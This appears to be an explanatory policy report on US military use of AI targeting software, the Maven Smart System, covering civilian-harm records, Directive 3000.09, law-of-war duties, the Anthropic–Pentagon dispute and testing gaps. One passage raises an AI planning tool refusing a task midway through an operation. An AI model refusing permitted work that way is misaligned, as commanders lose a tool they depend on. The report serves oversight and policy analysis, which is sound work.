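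When reporters asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the targeting technology. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, told The Independent that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

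The Maven Smart System's data tags may now provide better records. For a fair comparison, the military would need at least the following for each strike:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Whether AI found, identified or ranked the target, and which version | Separate strikes with AI from those without it |
| Rules in force, type of target, weapon and location | Compare similar strikes |
| Time spent on review and number of civilian deaths expected | See whether faster work means less checking |
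| Civilian deaths and injuries, always assessed by the same method | Calculate harm per strike |
| Planned strikes that staff cancelled, and why | Count attacks that AI helped prevent |

Analysts would also need enough strikes to compare. If civilians come to harm in one strike in seven and AI halves that risk, analysts would need about 300 strikes with AI and 300 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There were only 217 strikes in Somalia in total. The war with Iran had more than enough, but perhaps few without AI. The military could solve this by giving new software to some units a few months before others, while keeping them all under the same rules of engagement.

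Congress already requires a yearly report on civilian harm, and these records could go into it, with a classified annex if necessary. The report released in August 2026 acknowledged that two strikes in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Less information is now available about Somalia. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025 and has carried out at least 104 strikes there in 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

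The military could run a smaller test without waiting for new strikes. It could run its current detectors on stored video from past attacks, including ones that killed civilians, and count how often the software found people the crew had missed. The test should also include video of places where nobody was present, to count false alerts.

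## What do the rules require, and who tests the systems?

Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The policy covers weapons, so most of the software that finds and ranks targets falls under broader and vaguer rules. No public rule appears to require testing how many mistakes people make when using the Maven Smart System (MSS).

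### Human judgement without a human in the loop

The main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and appears to still be in force. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgement, but it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this wording from 2012 without clarifying it.

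Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a 5-kilometre square for two hours and attack any missile launcher it finds. Nobody approves the individual attacks, so no human is in the loop. But the commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the time. This broader input may be enough to meet the standard, according to *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

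The drone would still need special approval. A weapon is only semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. "Any missile launcher" is a type of target, so the drone counts as autonomous. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Among other things, they check that the drone will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or ask the operator.

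Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. When 20 missiles are approaching a ship, the crew may not have time to approve each shot, so a person on the loop watches and can stop the system. A rule that always required a human in the loop would forbid this. But the flexible wording also lets officials decide that very little judgement is appropriate.

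The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive binds only the Defense Department, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### Why the directive leaves out target lists

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". An officer can therefore use MSS to rank 200 targets without the senior officials' approval, even though the ranking may affect far more attacks than one drone could carry out.

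The boundary is less clear when MSS sends coordinates straight to a rocket launcher. A semi-autonomous weapon can include software that identifies targets, shows them to an operator and ranks the ones already selected, but it is unclear whether the digital link makes MSS part of the launcher. If it did, MSS would have to meet the directive's testing rules but still wouldn't need the senior review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

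MSS falls under the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. Under these principles, people remain responsible for how they use AI, and each AI capability must have well-defined uses and undergo testing throughout its life. The principles don't set a maximum error rate or specify who should take part in the tests. A 2024 presidential memorandum added guardrails for AI in national security, but the Brennan Center notes that agencies have broad discretion to waive them.

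### What the law of war requires of a commander

Commanders have the same duties under the law of war whether a target came from an analyst or from MSS. They must take feasible precautions, which include verifying that a target is military and reducing the risk to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is a school. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these precautions in most detail, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Directive 3000.09 also requires anyone who authorises or operates the weapons it covers to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

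What is feasible depends largely on the time available. If a launcher is about to fire, staff may be able to check only the live video and the no-strike list. If a building has been on a target list for six months, they can order a new satellite image and ask someone who knows the town. A 20-second approval may therefore be defensible for the launcher but very hard to defend for the building.

AI can also make more precautions feasible. If the checks Central Command has introduced since Minab can cover a whole target list overnight, a commander can't easily argue that there was no time to check it. But lawyers generally judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided. A commander who approved a target because the screen hid the age of its record may have a legal defence, even if the strike killed civilians. The design of the screen therefore matters a great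 deal, but few legal rules cover it.

### What Congress has added

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for reports and plans. Under section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The section also adds provisions on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to a summary of AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Lawmakers can now object to a waiver, but the section doesn't require their consent.

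Another provision of the same act may matter more for MSS. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that it requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones. If the framework covers the LLMs in MSS, it could give the Pentagon a consistent way to compare a replacement with the old model.

Lawmakers have proposed stricter rules for fiscal year 2027. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). None of these rules is binding yet. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael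 D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, and drafts often change.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy as a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He told the military to become an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people want from it. One of the strategy's seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

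Several of the orders affect testing. Hegseth wants the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Many of the Pentagon's AI requirements, including Directive 3000.09, are policy rather than law. It is unclear whether the board could waive the directive, which has its own waiver procedure.

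There is a good argument for deploying AI models quickly. They improve so fast that a model that has spent a year in testing might make more mistakes than an untested new one. But if the Pentagon replaces the model every few months, users may never become good at catching its errors.

The strategy also calls for future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and on its "mission impact". Usage could be a misleading measure, because someone who accepts every suggestion without checking also uses the system a lot. Mission impact would be a useful measure if it counted wrongly identified targets as well as struck ones.

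Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI now face a budget review. This could discourage comparisons of targeting cells that use the software with cells that don't. An exercise with both kinds of cell would probably pass the review, but a cautious commander might give every cell the software.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's terms for Claude, the first advanced LLM in MSS, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company enforced these limits through its contract and safeguards in the models, according to Fortune (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the limits, and on 26 February it refused.

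In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to run them, and that using them this way could endanger American troops and civilians (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer to work together on reliability. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule this out.

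The Pentagon's main concern was control over the software. The strategy calls for models without usage policies that could limit lawful military work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the later court opinion, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael also pointed to Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

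Both the Pentagon and Anthropic have a point. A commander can't depend on a planning tool that might refuse a task halfway through an operation, and it is reasonable to want elected officials rather than a supplier to decide what the military may do. But Congress has done little to regulate military AI, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after a review, so Anthropic's terms for those weapons were stricter than the Pentagon's rules.

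The two sides also disagree about how reliable an LLM would be in such a weapon, and tests could help settle that. Neither limit covered decision support, so the dispute was not about whether Claude could help staff work through target lists in MSS while a person made the decisions.

### Two courts and two answers

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The label goes further than ending a contract because it bars other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but objected that the label was meant for America's adversaries and had never before been applied to an American company.

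Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

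The second law covers the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a company can manipulate its product without a bad motive, since the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Henderson disagreed, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, makes a similar argument, although CCIA's members have an interest in keeping control of their contracts.

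The Pentagon can keep removing Claude for now, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the government. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

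### Who does the testing?

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system works as designed. They might run a detector on 5,000 labelled images and calculate its precision and recall. In operational testing, ordinary users do their jobs with the system under realistic conditions. For a detector, those conditions could include a tired night shift, a slow network and an enemy that uses inflatable decoy launchers. A detector could pass developmental testing easily and fail operational testing because its users had stopped looking at the images.

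Directive 3000.09 requires both kinds of test for the weapons it covers, and more tests when the software changes. The military services must test their own weapons. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is separate from the services, sets standards and evaluates whether the programmes it oversees have met them. This independence is valuable because a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a system will be reluctant to report that it doesn't work.

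The Pentagon cut the office's staff by half in 2025. The Brennan Center doubts that the Pentagon can still meet the directive's requirements, and wants Congress to reverse the cuts. The cuts don't prove that testing has got worse, because the services can still run thorough tests. But fewer independent reviewers now check the results, while the Pentagon is trying to field AI faster.

Testers also need to know what a system is supposed to achieve. MSS is central to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to link the command systems of all the services and allies. According to CSIS, GAO, Congress's auditor, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide this effort and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. GAO had made a similar complaint about predictive maintenance. It also found limited awareness of lessons from earlier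 experiments, so one service could repeat a mistake another had already discovered.

A useful goal would cover both speed and accuracy. For example, the Pentagon could aim to halve the time from detection to approval without increasing the share of targets that are wrongly identified.

### What programme-of-record status changes

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a programme of record, with its own place in the defence budget. Harper reports a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Feinberg also asked for options to move MSS into a new office for linking command systems.

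The new status should make MSS easier to oversee, because Congress can see what it costs and ask a particular office about its performance. But it doesn't automatically require a particular test. The testing required depends on how the Pentagon classifies the programme and whether the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides to oversee it. Large weapons programmes normally have to pass an operational test before full production. Software changes often and has no production line, so the Pentagon's usual process for buying it relies more on repeated smaller tests and on users' assessments of its value. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a test plan for MSS.

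The order also came late. By March 2026, the military had already used MSS in several conflicts, and tens of thousands of people had accounts. An operational test could still find errors, but it would now be much harder for the Pentagon to withdraw the system after a bad result.

### Testing the person and the system together

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring a test of people and machines working together. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that the weapon's controls, training and procedures "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgement. Someone therefore has to show that operators can exercise judgement with the real controls. But the directive sets no standard for how often they must be right, and it doesn't require a comparison with people or machines working alone.

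The other rules require even less:

| Rule | Does it cover MSS? | What has to be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably not | Whether operators can exercise judgement |
| AI principles of 2020 | Yes | Safety, security and effectiveness of the AI |
| January 2026 strategy | Yes | Usage and mission impact |
| Defence act for 2026 | Probably its LLMs | AI models, under a standard framework |

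The Pentagon could meet all of these requirements without measuring how many wrong labels its analysts accept. Assessments of "effectiveness" and "mission impact" could include that number, but no public rule requires it. The Pentagon may test for this in secret, or individual units may run their own tests.

A joint test doesn't have to delay new models much. At 20 minutes per file, a test on 200 old target files would take each member of a targeting cell about 67 hours, or a little over eight working days. That would fit within Hegseth's 30-day deadline if the files were ready in advance. Testers would need fresh files for each new model, because people who had seen the old ones might remember the answers.
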